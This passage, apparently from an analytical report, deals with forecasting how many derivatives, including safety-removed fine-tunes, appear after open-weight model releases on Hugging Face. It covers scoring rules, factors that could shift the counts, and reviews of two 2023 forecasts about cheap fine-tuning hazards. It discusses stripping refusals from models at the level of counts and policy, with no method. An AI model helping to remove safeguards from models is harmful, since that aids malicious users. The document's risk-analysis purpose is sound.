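The count should include every public model on Hugging Face that names the release as its direct base and comes from an account other than the developer's. The forecaster, or a neutral judge, makes the count at noon UTC on the stated day and saves the list. If no release matches the description by 31 March 2027, the questions are void, because answering "no" would treat the absence of a release as slow uptake.

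To count as safety-removed, a version must be labeled that way and should answer at least half of the requests that the original refuses from a fixed set. A person should check the answers. If the original refuses almost none of the requests in the set, that forecasting question is void too.

The standard measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score. For a forecast probability p, it is

(p − o)²

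where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Good scores on repackaged copies will prove little, since nearly everyone expects those to appear. The comparison should be with a forecaster who simply repeats the rate from past releases.

For a range, the score should reward accuracy without rewarding excessive width. With an 80% range from l to u and an actual count a, one suitable score is

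ln(u/l), plus 10 × ln(l/a) if a is below the range, or 10 × ln(a/u) if a is above it

If the count is zero, 1 must be added to every figure before scoring. The 90-day range of 100 to 1,500 scores 2.7 if the count falls inside it and 7.8 if the count turns out to be 2,500. A more cautious range of 10 to 15,000 would score 7.3 in both cases, so a very wide range scores almost as badly as a moderate miss.

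One release is not enough to judge a method. If the count is high after 30 days, it will probably also be high after 90 and 365 days, so the three answers are closer to one test than to three. Scoring twenty releases under the same rules would provide much more evidence.

### What could break the pattern

A new tool could make all the counts too low, just as automation increased the number of safety-removed models. Suppose the 30-billion-parameter model has a 7% chance of passing 5,000 derivatives in a year without such a tool and a 40% chance with one. If there is a 10% chance that someone will release a comparable tool for making derivatives in general, the overall chance is

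0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 40% ≈ 10%

The median barely moves, so a forecaster who worries about new tools should mainly raise the top of the range. Automated accounts could have the same effect.

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the source that would settle these questions, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia hardware. That promise matters to Nvidia's competitors because Nvidia was one of the two companies that published the most new models there in 2026. Forecasters also depend on features such as public creation dates and parent tags. If the new owner changed those, a question might become impossible to resolve even if people were making as many derivatives as before. Forecasters can reduce that risk by naming a second source in advance,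 such as a saved daily copy of the public records.

A stricter hub policy could lower the count more than it lowers use, because copies survive elsewhere, as they did after Civitai banned models of real people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such removals as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but not to motivated ones. Anyone forecasting harm would want to know the size of each group, which hub records can't show.

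Legal restrictions would disrupt the pattern more. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and declined to introduce one, according to Mozilla. A future ban could also affect Chinese models if it stopped an American company from hosting them. People would still have the weights they had already downloaded, so derivatives of older models would continue to appear, perhaps on other sites.

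Developers can also limit access themselves. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists options between a closed service and full release, including access for approved researchers only. The effect depends on how strict the limits are. People built on FLUX.1-dev even though they had to accept its terms first, and LLaMA's weights, released only to researchers, leaked after about a week.

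If a major developer stopped releasing open models, the effect would depend on which one it was. Alibaba already keeps some models closed; Epoch AI's data list Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an online service. If it kept all new ones closed, the family behind most new derivatives would get no new open models. Older Qwen models would still attract some derivatives, as older Llama models did after Meta slowed down, and other developers' models would probably attract more. 凤凰网 reports that Thinking Machines, Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection all released well-received open models in autumn 2026. One of them, Inkling-2-Mini, collected 6,921 likes in 13 days, a record for a Western model. A forecast for a single Qwen release would no longer apply, but a forecast for the whole hub might be only slightly too high.

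### Two forecasts from 2023

In May 2023, about ten weeks after Meta announced LLaMA, the research firm SemiAnalysis published *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, a leaked memo by a Google researcher. He argued that open-model developers were quickly catching up with Google and OpenAI, largely because LoRA had made fine-tuning cheap. He expected rapid iteration on small models to beat slow work on giant ones, and thought few people would pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. He saw Meta as the clear winner because open developers were building on its model.

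The memo was right about cheap adaptation. Adapters now make up most of the recorded derivatives of Qwen models. Its view of Meta was accurate for a while, but Mistral led in new derivatives by the end of 2023, and Qwen later overtook Meta. The memo was less accurate about small models. The strongest open models of 2026 came from well-funded companies, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 43 times as many as the largest original LLaMA model.

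The prediction about paying customers is harder to score because it depended on free models being about as good as paid ones, and the memo didn't define that. Closed models kept a lead of a few months, and people paid heavily for it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026 and attribute it to coding and agent work. Anyone who read the memo in 2023 as a forecast that closed developers would lose their customers would have been badly wrong, though its defenders can still reply that free models never became about as good.

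In December 2023 Chan, Bucknall, Bradley and Krueger made a more cautious argument in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*. They expected fine-tuning to become cheaper and easier to share among many people, and warned that this might help malicious users and make dangerous models harder to oversee.

Fine-tuning did become much more accessible, and oversight became harder as people republished models under neutral names and on several sites. The record on malicious use is mixed. Adapters trained to depict real people, including victims of child abuse, are clear examples of harm that depended on cheap fine-tuning. For biological and cyber attacks, the public record contains tests and advertised tools but little evidence of serious harm from a derivative model.

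Neither text gave probabilities or dates, so neither can receive a Brier score. "May increase hazards" would have been hard to prove wrong. A scorable version might have given a probability that, by the end of 2026, a court or government agency would publicly attribute a cyberattack costing more than $10 million to a fine-tuned open model.

### The dispute over what derivative counts show

People who worry about open releases can point out that the first copies appear quickly and that after a few days nobody can remove them all. On this view, it doesn't matter that most derivatives have hardly any users, because one working copy is enough for a person who knows how to use it.

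Sceptics can reply that the counts mostly describe files that hardly anyone downloads, and that even a very popular model may do little useful work. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although it was the most downloaded model in its size class. That is surely an exaggeration, given how much traffic DeepSeek's models had on OpenRouter in 2025, but R1 probably did attract more attention than paid work. Cloutier and colleagues see GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as different because those models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that companies pay for.

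Mozilla's survey of developers partly supports the sceptics. It found that 79% of developers use open models and 71% use closed ones, but open models reach production 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla attributes this gap more to missing tools than to weak models. A developer who tries a model and gives up may still leave a fine-tune on the hub.

Revenue is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks. When it announced its report, Mozilla said that open models power roughly a third of real-world AI use but capture only 4% of revenue. Low prices could explain nearly all of that difference. 凤凰网 reports that open models cost about a tenth as much as closed ones in some uses. If that held everywhere, their share of revenue would be

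(1/3 × 0.1) / (1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 1) ≈ 5%

Self-hosted models may bring in no revenue, which would lower the share further. So models with a small share of revenue could still do a large amount of useful work.

The two sides disagree more about which harms matter than about the record. Some harms grow with the number of users, as with sexual images of classmates. Forecasting these requires figures on actual use, because a count of adapters can include many that nobody uses. For a disaster that one capable group could cause, the date of the first working copy matters far more than the date of the thousandth. Derivative records are good evidence of availability, but they contain almost nothing about how many such groups exist or whether they could succeed only with a model's help.

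Some researchers have tried to forecast the rare disasters directly. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur. Such predictions are hard to score before an attack happens. Even after one, scoring any that concern modified open models would require investigators to identify the attackers' model, which is difficult when it ran on a private computer.
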